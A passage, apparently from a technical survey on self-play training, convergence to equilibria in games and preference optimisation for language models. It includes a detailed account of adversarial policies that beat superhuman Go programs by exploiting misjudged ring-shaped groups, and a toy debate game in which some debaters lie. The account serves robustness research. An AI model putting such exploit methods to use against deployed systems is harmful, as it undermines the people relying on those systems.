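The best-known systems trained this way play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) uses regularised Nash dynamics, a moving-anchor method. The method penalises the network for departing from a reference strategy, trains it until play roughly settles, and then uses the result as the new reference. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash finds each fixed point with a neural version of the replicator equation.

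Play under that equation can cycle forever without a penalty. Adding a KL penalty of strength α makes the KL divergence of the penalised equilibrium from the current strategy shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt), as a short calculation shows.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website, which placed it third in the 2022 ranking. These figures come from the DeepNash paper, as quoted in the LessWrong thread *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*.

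Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present the system Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They start training with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduce both together. Keeping the two matched in size damps the cycles, and a weaker penalty late in training distorts the strategy less. Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

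The match was also a modest test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned an extra $100 for each win. A trained attacker could play millions of games against a frozen copy, so 20 human games can't rule out a hidden weakness. Ataraxos also searches before each move and applies one more regularised update to that decision, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty during training.

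### Exploitability in games with hidden information

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured exploitability exactly in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that computes the best reply in five games small enough for this but large enough to need a neural network. One is liar's dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are "classical" and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again in the classical versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

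They compared seven training methods over 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods (magnetic mirror descent and the common algorithms PPO and PPG), in which a single network played both sides. The other four included neural fictitious self-play, regularised Nash dynamics and PSRO, which trains against a growing set of earlier opponents. None of these four outperformed the three policy-gradient methods, which did about equally well.

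A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the worst possible exploitability is 1. Magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. If no game is drawn, 0.20 means a perfect opponent wins 60% of the time. PSRO scored 0.75 or worse in abrupt dark Hex with 90% of the settings tried. Conventional solvers that work through the whole game reached about 0.001, so the networks were still far from equilibrium. Preliminary runs suggested all the methods would improve with more training.

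The penalty seems to explain why simple self-play did so well. Policy-gradient methods usually include an entropy bonus, which rewards random play, and maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from an even mixture of actions. Rudolph and colleagues found that changing the bonus alone drastically changed exploitability. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who reported that PPO failed in such games may have used too small a bonus.

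This is good evidence that one network with a fixed penalty can avoid the worst failures of self-play. It supports moving anchors less, because regularised Nash dynamics usually did worse than a plain entropy bonus. But Rudolph and colleagues expected the policy-gradient methods to win and did the tuning themselves, and they ask readers to scrutinise their role in it. They varied most settings only up to eightfold in either direction, so the competing methods may have better settings that were not tried. Four of the five games are also closely related.

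### Preference games for language models

In the preference games mentioned earlier, a judge chooses between two answers from a language model. If P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the judge prefers x's answer to y's, the payoff f(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − ½ is symmetric and zero-sum. At equilibrium, the model wins at least 50% of comparisons against any rival. Ordinary preference training assumes that each answer has a score, which rules out cyclic preferences, but a mixed population can have them.

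Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. At each step, the model trains against a blend of itself and the reference, and the last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) solves the same penalised game with a simpler loss and uses the current model as the opponent.

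Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) has no fixed reference. It approximates multiplicative weights, so only the average of its models approaches equilibrium. It also needs an estimate of each answer's win rate. According to *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, an estimate accurate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 queries to the judge per answer.

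*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) applies the moving anchor to this game. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. The first test used three answers, a, b and c, where b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. SPPO circled this point, and repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, swung between strategies that almost always gave a single answer. INPO settled at a different point, and only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

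The error from a fixed penalty can be small. In this game, suppose the penalty has strength 0.1 and the reference is the experiment's starting point, which gives the answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The penalised equilibrium is then about 0.275, 0.280 and 0.445. The best rival always gives answer c and wins 53% of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations. The table gives the win rates of COMAL's best checkpoint against the best checkpoint from every other method. IPO is a variant of DPO that allows cyclic preferences, and its repeated version is close to unpenalised self-play.

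| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 70.6% |
| IPO, one pass | 68.8% |
| IPO, repeated | 55.9% |
| INPO, strong penalty | 55.2% |
| INPO, weak penalty | 51.3% |

Repeated IPO improved fastest at first but soon fell behind, and its answers grew much longer. INPO began to decline after five passes through the data, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. Only the last row isolates the effect of the moving anchor, because COMAL and INPO with a weak penalty were the same run for the first two passes. The test used the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, so 51.3% is less than one standard error above 50%.

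The same 8-billion-parameter judge model provided both the training signal and the test results, so the win rates don't show whether people would prefer COMAL's answers. They also don't measure exploitability, because none of the opponents was trained specifically to beat COMAL.

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) combine magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet. They prove that exact solutions of the successive penalised games converge to the equilibrium of the original game, and they extend the analysis to approximate solutions. They train a single model against its own iterates.

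| Method | What the last iterate converges to, in theory |
|---|---|
| SPPO, repeated IPO | Nothing in general; only the average converges |
| Nash-MD, INPO | The equilibrium of the penalised game |
| COMAL, magnetic preference optimisation | The original equilibrium, if training solves each penalised game |
| Optimistic updates | The original equilibrium, if it is unique |

The last row updates an earlier result. The conference version of *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* proves that the last iterate of its method converges exponentially fast without any penalty on the game, if the equilibrium is unique. It also notes that preference training typically runs for only about three iterations, which is too few to distinguish slow convergence from the start of a cycle.

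### Is it the right game?

Critics of the penalty object that the penalised game's equilibrium loses the 50% guarantee that motivated the preference game. One answer is that the original equilibrium can also be undesirable. Cai and Zheng show that it can collapse to a single answer favoured by a bare majority, whereas a penalty preserves some variety. This defence doesn't justify a penalty in debate, because the theorems about honesty in debate concern the original game.

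The other solution is to move the anchor. COMAL's theorem shows that each exact round leaves the model no further from equilibrium, in KL divergence, and that the sequence converges to an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the answers that the starting model can produce. This may hold in theory, because a language model gives almost every answer some probability. In practice, training uses sampled answers, which may never include one whose probability is e⁻³⁰⁰.

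The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact solution of each penalised game. Wang and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell when a language model has reached that solution, so they move the magnet after a fixed number of iterations. Liu and colleagues move theirs when progress stalls, which could mean that the model has converged or that it has overfitted.

The most serious assumption is that the penalty is strongly convex in the parameters being trained. A KL penalty is strongly convex in the probabilities of the answers but not necessarily in a network's weights, so the proofs that there is a single equilibrium and that training converges from any starting point don't carry over to a network.

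SGA and anchoring can both lead to a point that loses to every other point, even if every anchored round is solved exactly. The origin is such a point in the rotation game with 0.05(|x|² − |y|²) added to the payoff, yet SGA converged to it. With an anchor of strength 1, each round reduces the network's distance from the origin to 0.74 times its previous value. Any strength between 0.1 and about 5 also brings the network closer each round. Both methods can turn strong rotation into an inward pull that outweighs a weak outward push.

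A moving anchor does avoid another kind of error, which is adding stopping points that the original game doesn't have. In the one-parameter game with payoff ¼x² − ¼y², where consensus optimization could converge to the worst strategy, zero, an anchor at c with strength 1 makes training stop at 2c. If the anchor stays at c, the network never improves further. If the anchor moves to each new stopping point, the network reaches 4c, then 8c, and keeps improving. In general, a moving anchor can come to rest only where the original self-play gradient is zero.

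## The view that the network must also face past opponents

The fourth view is that training should include other opponents, such as earlier checkpoints or agents trained to find the network's weaknesses. A network that trains only against its current self is not rewarded for being able to beat strategies it has stopped using. Supporters cite DeepMind's StarCraft program and a series of attacks on Go programs. Sceptics cite AlphaZero, which became superhuman without training against stored opponents.

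### Why one opponent may not be enough

If a game's cyclic component is large, there may be no agent that beats all the others. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* concludes that training should then aim for a good population of agents instead of a single best one.

The paper compares two populations by letting each side choose the probabilities with which it draws an agent from its own population. The relative population performance is the average payoff when both sides choose optimally. A population of rock and paper scores 1 against a population of scissors alone, because it can always play rock. Adding an agent can't lower a population's score, since that side can choose never to draw it.

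A single network can still play an equilibrium by randomising, and old opponents may help it get there by keeping useful skills rewarded. In the toy debate game, suppose unguarded debaters beat alert ones by a margin c, and a share q of the opponents in training lie. An alert debater then earns 2q − c(1 − q) more than an unguarded one. This is positive when q exceeds c/(2 + c), which is also the rate of lying at equilibrium. With c = 0.1, training rewards alertness as long as more than about 5% of opponents lie. If c is zero, any share of liars above zero is enough. A pool of old opponents can supply those liars after the network has become honest.

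### Policy-space response oracles

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced the standard method for building a population in 2017, under the name policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with one or more agents and repeats four steps:

1. Play every agent against every other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Give each agent a probability, based on the table.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
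4. Add the new agent to the population.

The variants differ in the second step. Putting all the probability on the newest agent gives self-play, and giving every agent equal probability gives a form of fictitious play. The Nash-weighted variant takes its probabilities from the equilibrium of the payoff table, treating each agent as a single move.

Suppose the first agent, M, plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows the Nash-weighted variant with exact best replies.

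| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability of that mixture | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 1/4 | Paper |
| M, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| M, paper, scissors | 2/3 M, 1/6 paper, 1/6 scissors | 0 | None that wins |

Playing M two thirds of the time contributes 1/3 rock, 1/6 paper and 1/6 scissors. Playing the pure paper and pure scissors agents one sixth of the time each supplies the rest, so the final mixture plays each move a third of the time. To use the mixture, a developer draws one of the three agents at random with these probabilities for each game.

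Exploitability rose from 1/4 to 1 before it fell to 0. In the second round, paper beats M and nothing in the population beats paper, so paper looks safe in the table. *A-PSRO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the table's equilibrium can be more exploitable than one of the agents in it. Its method instead moves the mixture a small distance towards whichever pure strategy reduces exploitability most. This always reduces exploitability if the mixture is not yet an equilibrium and the step is small enough, but it requires searching all the pure strategies.

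With exact best replies and finitely many strategies, Nash-weighted PSRO must eventually reach an equilibrium, because every round before that adds a new strategy to the population. This guarantee is of little practical use, since even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct pure strategies. In large games, the replies are also not exact, because they come from reinforcement learning, which can get stuck. If the learner finds no winning reply to the mixture, either the mixture is an equilibrium or the learner has missed a winning reply.

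*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* also introduced a "rectified" variant, in which each agent with a positive equilibrium probability trains only against the agents it beats or ties with. Without this restriction, the population would lose variety, because training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors.

The paper tested the methods on two highly cyclic games about dividing resources, Colonel Blotto and a smooth relative, differentiable Lotto. With the same number of training calls, the rectified variant did best, the Nash-weighted and equal-weighted variants did about equally well, and the final self-play agent did worst. That comparison favours populations, because a single agent can't switch strategies. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly beat the Nash-weighted and equal-weighted variants in Blotto,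 though it still came last in Lotto. So in Blotto, much of the populations' advantage over self-play came from keeping the old agents.

### Old opponents can make rotation worse

A simpler method is to continue ordinary gradient training but replace some current opponents with old checkpoints. This can preserve skills, but it does not damp rotation. SGA's update, v + λAv, amounts to training against a slightly later copy. Training against a copy from a time τ ago instead gives v − τAv. In the rotation game Av = −θ, so the update becomes v + τθ, and the extra term pushes the network away from the equilibrium.

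For example, suppose half the games are against the current copy and half against the copy from ten steps earlier. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by almost 3% per step, compared with 0.5% in plain self-play. If the strategies must stay within a disc, the network ends up circling near the rim, where its exploitability is highest.

PSRO avoids this problem because it outputs a mixture of agents. Three agents spaced evenly around the rim average to the centre, which is the equilibrium. A developer who trains with a pool but deploys only the newest network doesn't get that benefit.

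The Nash weights can also leave out opponents that are useful for training. In the toy debate game without the margin c, no equilibrium includes lying, so Nash-weighted training stops rewarding alertness once the population contains an alert debater. This does no harm if the developer deploys the mixture, which still includes alert debaters, but the newest agent on its own might be unguarded. Equal weights would keep some liars among its opponents.

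### One network as a whole population

A single network can represent a whole population. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, train one network that takes as input the state of the game and a list of opponent probabilities. For each list, the network learns to play a good reply to that mixture of opponents. The opponents are the same network given other lists, so one set of weights still plays both sides.

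The lists form a table in which each strategy trains only against those above it. The first is a fixed starting strategy, the second replies to the first, the third replies to a mixture of the first two, and so on. In the Nash-weighted version, a new strategy gets its own training goal only when the previous one has a positive probability in the equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, this version learned the three pure moves and then trained a final strategy against their equilibrium mixture.

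Sharing one network lets each new strategy reuse basic skills instead of learning them again. In one test game, Liu and colleagues found strategies that beat strong opponents and that separate training had missed. They also prove that the method reaches an equilibrium if it has room for enough strategies and finds good enough replies. However, an update that improves one strategy can also change the others, so the old opponents are no longer frozen. *NeuPL* therefore keeps training all the strategies at once.

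*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) extends the method so that the network can reply to any mixture of the population. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, training on randomly drawn mixtures makes the network more robust.

An extra input doesn't remove cycles by itself. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues studied one network that is told which type of player it is, such as White or Black in chess, in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020). They showed that its gradient is the self-play gradient of a larger symmetric game, in which each player submits one strategy for all the types. Their convergence proof needs a bounded measure of skill that rises by at least a fixed amount whenever the network finds a sizeable improvement on its current play, so that only a limited number of such improvements are possible.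 Rock-paper-scissors has no such measure, because a series of improvements can lead back to the starting strategy.

### How cyclic are real games?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width stands for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near the best and worst play. If this is right, self-play needs varied opponents early on but fewer as the network improves.

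"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games like Go contain enormous cycles of strategies at middling levels of skill, in which each strategy beats the next. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its opening moves while either player can still win. One can then design 2ⁿ strategies that each signal their own number, read the opponent's, and play out the result that a prearranged table gives for that pair. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. In Go the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies often lose on purpose, so the theorem shows nothing about strong play.

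Czarnecki and colleagues looked for evidence about strong play by sampling strategies from nine games. In most of them, they ran tree-search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose, to get about 1,000 agents per game. They computed the equilibrium of the payoff table, grouped the agents included in that equilibrium as the top layer, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. The layers were largest at medium skill and shrank towards both ends. Games designed for theorists showed a different pattern; in Blotto, for example, the layers kept growing with skill.

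They also simulated learning with pools of different sizes. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the pool on average replaced the oldest member. With small pools, learning went round in cycles, but above a critical size it converged to the strongest agent in almost every real game. No pool size stopped the cycling in the disc game, while a pool of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

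The sample may make the top look narrower than it is. Tree-search programs that differ only in depth and random seed play similarly, so the sample is unlikely to include a strange strategy that beats strong players but loses to weak ones. The attacks on full-size Go programs described below found such a strategy. The Go agents in the sample also played on a 3×3 board rather than a full-size one.

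### From AlphaGo to OpenAI Five

DeepMind used a pool of past opponents in the original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After learning from human games, its policy network trained by reinforcement learning against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, to avoid fitting too closely to its current opponent. AlphaGo Zero dropped the pool in 2017. Its best network so far played both sides, and a new network replaced it only after winning at least 55% of the games in a trial match. AlphaZero dropped the trial match and always used the latest network.

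Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that good starting strategies and built-in search place a system high on the spinning top, where it needs fewer opponents. AlphaGo Zero started from random play but, unlike AlphaGo, chose its moves in training by tree search. The search looks for replies to the network's own plans, so it partly substitutes for a varied set of opponents. AlphaZero's success doesn't show that plain gradient steps would have worked as well, because its network learned to imitate the results of the search.

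OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions. Czarnecki and colleagues note that human players still found ways to exploit it.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, gives the clearest comparison of training with and without past opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players with all three races in the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its "league" of three kinds of agent. Main agents play against themselves and all past players, and meet the opponents that still beat them most often. Main exploiters train only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters look for weaknesses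 shared by the whole league.

In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents for the main agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring those that still win | 1,273 | 70% |
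| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half past versions that still win | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past opponents to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of games. But it raised the lowest win rate from 46% to 71%, so the agent forgot much less. Training only against past opponents gave a much lower rating, probably because most old versions were too weak to teach the agent anything new.

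Exploiters, the opponents that look for weaknesses, seem to help more than old checkpoints. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's relative population performance rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. AlphaStar's success also depended on regularisation. In another comparison, a penalty for departing from human play raised the rating from 1,020 to 1,400.

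Late in training, the equilibrium over the whole league put little weight on old players, which suggests that the main agents were not cycling. Vinyals and colleagues warn that AlphaStar's online ranking doesn't directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Its opponents didn't know whom they were facing and couldn't practise against it.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Each attacker started from random play and faced frozen versions of KataGo, with stronger ones introduced as it improved. It could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights.

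Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely. The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a deeper weakness. KataGo can misjudge whether a large ring-shaped group of its stones is safe. It often predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until just before it loses the group.

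KataGo is much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but the second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. KataGo's exploitability there is therefore at least about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

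The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a superhuman player that beats amateurs. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's rating couldn't reflect this weakness, because a rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met, and none of KataGo's usual opponents played like the attacker. Exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the player, even if nobody has trained that opponent yet.

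A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people used the method to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues used a different attack to beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search, and in 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

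### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker was almost completely ineffective, winning none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

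*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. New attackers beat all of these defences.

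| Defended program | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack unrelated to rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
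| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original attacker, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. More search also helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when the network searched 65,536 positions per move.

The arms race is the closest of these tests to training with a pool. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker, and its training data still included games from all earlier rounds. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers but lost 81% of games to the separately trained attacker, which had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender. That attacker used another version of the ring attack. People find such versions about equally easy to defend against, but the defender had not learned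 a general defense.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning will rarely build a position that both sides misjudge, and if it does, neither side may notice. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as a general limitation of neural networks. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these exploits among the imperfections of programs trained like AlphaZero.

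### What a pool costs and what it can miss

AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 specialised chips each, and nine of the 12 served only as opponents. The league stored almost 900 players. A full payoff table for them would need results for about 400,000 pairs. For a language model, each stored opponent may also be a full set of weights, unless one conditioned network can represent them all.

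The extra computation doesn't guarantee a better result. In Rudolph and colleagues' hidden-information games, PSRO did no better than a single network trained with an entropy bonus. PSRO may need more training than their runs allowed, since it has to produce many agents instead of one.

AlphaZero beat the strongest programs of its time without a pool of past opponents, but the attack on its replica shows that training this way was not enough for low exploitability. However, nobody appears to have trained a superhuman Go program with a full league from the start, so the Go results are stronger evidence against plain self-play than for pools. Both Go papers suggest PSRO and the regularised method behind DeepNash as possible remedies.

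A pool can protect a network only against strategies similar to those it contains, and finding new ones takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for ways to find varied attacks with less computation. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate when retraining their attacker against the defended KataGo than when attacking the undefended version. They think that much more defensive training might make KataGo take too much computation to exploit, even if some winning strategy still exists.

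## The view that no training rule can be guaranteed

Every guarantee so far has come with a condition, such as starting close to equilibrium, exact best replies or a penalty that is convex in the weights. The most sceptical view is that theorists can't remove all such conditions, because in some symmetric zero-sum games no practical method can find an equilibrium. The argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Supporters of this view conclude that assurance has to come from the design of the game and from checks on the finished network.

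### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

The relevant class of problems, PPAD, is easiest to understand through a puzzle in which one-way arrows join a huge set of nodes. Each node has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, and a short program computes both. Given one node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. Such a node must exist, because the known path can't merge with another or loop back, and the number of nodes is finite. Following the arrows always works, but if each node's name has 100 bits, the path could be 10³⁰ steps long.

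PPAD consists of the search problems that a fast program can translate into this puzzle. A program is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to PPAD and is as hard as any other problem in it. One example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game whose payoffs need not add up to zero. Most theorists believe that no fast program solves PPAD-complete problems (PPAD ≠ P), but nobody has proved it.

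### Hiding any symmetric game in a zero-sum one

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), proves that finding a symmetric first-order equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game is PPAD-complete, even if the payoff is quadratic.

The proof hides an arbitrary symmetric game in the payoff. Let R be the payoff table of a symmetric game that need not be zero-sum, so that Rᵢⱼ is what a player earns by choosing i against j. Split R into a symmetric part S = (R + Rᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (R − Rᵀ)/2. Two players now choose lists of probabilities x and y, and the first receives

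f(x, y) = ½xᵀSx − ½yᵀSy + xᵀAy.

Swapping x and y flips the sign, so this is a symmetric zero-sum game. Its self-play gradient is

v(x) = Sx + Ax = Rx,

which lists what each choice earns in the hidden game against an opponent who plays x. At a first-order equilibrium, moving probability from one choice to another brings no gain, so x uses only the choices that earn most against x itself. This is exactly the condition for x to be a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the hidden game. S and A are also the matrices that earlier sections used for pull and rotation.

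Chicken makes a small example. Suppose a driver who stays on course earns 1 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve they earn nothing, and if both stay on course each loses 3. If the two players stay on course with probabilities p and q, the construction gives

f = (p − 3p²/2) − (q − 3q²/2).

This game is a contest between two ratings. The rating is highest at p = 1/3, the symmetric equilibrium of Chicken. With two choices, finding the equilibrium is always this easy because the rotation disappears. With many choices, R can encode any two-player game, since a standard conversion makes any such game symmetric. A method that always found symmetric first-order equilibria quickly would therefore solve every two-player game quickly.

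The result holds for an error of 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of choices and c is any positive constant. Even if a fixed error is allowed, the problem can't be solved in polynomial time, assuming the path puzzle takes nearly exponential time.

### Why identical players can't avoid the problem

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a theorem about training in which both players run the same deterministic algorithm from the same starting point, and each chooses its next strategy from the gradients it has received. In a symmetric game, the players then stay identical, like the two copies in the section on gradients. No such algorithm can always reach a first-order equilibrium in polynomial time unless PPAD = P, because doing so would solve a PPAD-complete problem.

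The theorem covers plain gradient steps, and optimistic and extragradient steps if both players update at the same time. It still applies when the anchors move, because each player computes its anchors from its own past strategies. The theorem's definition of an algorithm excludes second derivatives, so it doesn't cover SGA, which uses them. The first result does cover SGA, because it applies to every deterministic polynomial-time method that outputs a single strategy for both sides.

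Both players always use the same strategy because they share one network, whereas random sampling could make two separate networks learn different strategies. Both theorems concern deterministic algorithms, so they don't rule out a fast randomised method, though theorists would find one almost as surprising as a fast deterministic method.

Two separate networks could settle on different strategies, but a game may have no first-order equilibrium in which the players' strategies differ. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. They use the payoff f(x, y) = xᵀBx − yᵀBy, where each player tries to increase its own term, xᵀBx for one and yᵀBy for the other. They build B from a graph so that each player always has one rest point, and has others only if the graph contains k nodes that all link to one another. The networks can therefore settle on clearly different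 strategies only if the graph has such a group, and deciding whether it does is a classic NP-hard problem.

### Which games are hard

These theorems concern the worst case, so some method may still work on every game a developer cares about. A game must also have both an outward push and rotation to be hard. If S is zero, the game is an ordinary payoff table, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. As earlier sections showed, extragradient steps converge if S pulls inward in every direction, and plain training increases a rating if A is zero. Neural networks can easily have both the push and the rotation.

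Games given as payoff tables are easy to solve, but that helps little in debate. A 100-word statement from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table would never finish.

The theorem about identical players does not cover alternating updates, because the second player responds to a strategy that has already changed. In 2025 theorists did not know whether finding any first-order equilibrium, symmetric or not, was hard when each player chooses freely from its own set. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that this problem is PPAD-hard.

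Hardness proofs for general games often make one player imitate the other. But in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by moving closer to the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore combined two PPAD-hard problems. The first is to find consistent values for the gates of a circuit, where the distance between matching parts of x and y encodes each value. If a gate is inconsistent, some of those matching parts must be almost equal, and the almost equal parts solve the second problem, so any equilibrium solves at least one of the two.

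Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then removed the assumption that PPAD ≠ P. They considered methods that learn about a game only by evaluating its payoff and gradient. In the worst case, the number of evaluations they need grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with unlimited computation between evaluations. The table compares this result with those for easier problems, using d for the number of parameters and ε for the permitted error.

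| Problem | Evaluations that suffice or are necessary |
|---|---|
| One player, any smooth payoff | Proportional to 1/ε² suffices |
| Two players, both payoffs concave | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) suffices |
| Two players, one payoff concave | Polynomial in d and 1/ε suffices |
| Two players, neither payoff concave | Exponential in d is necessary in the worst case |

The results in both 2026 papers are for games with two roles, but they also apply to a shared network. Let u(a, b) be the payoff of a hard game. Give the network separate parameters a and b for the two roles, and assign the roles by coin toss. Self-play is then ordinary min-max training on u (see the section on gradients), so the network reaches a first-order equilibrium only if it finds one for u. Using two networks, with parameters (a, b) and (a′, b′), doesn't help, because if they are at a first-order equilibrium, a and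 b′ form one for u. Alternating updates therefore don't avoid these results in general, even in symmetric games.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends hardness to two dimensions, though for a smaller class of problems than PPAD. A grid search can find rough solutions there, so the problem can only be hard at very high accuracy, which training rarely needs.

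Worst-case hardness doesn't mean that self-play will fail in practice. Finding the best weights for an ordinary neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet deep learning works. But in ordinary training, small enough steps keep reducing the loss until the weights reach a point where small changes no longer help. Bernasconi and Castiglioni point out that min-max training has no such steadily improving quantity, which is consistent with its tendency to cycle.

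Training is also unlikely to produce optimal debaters quickly for every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate can settle in theory. Those debaters would be fast programs for solving every problem in the class, and hardly anyone thinks programs like that exist. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, likewise stress that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. A realistic guarantee must therefore be limited to questions on which the debaters can feasibly play well.

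### The safety case's equilibrium claims

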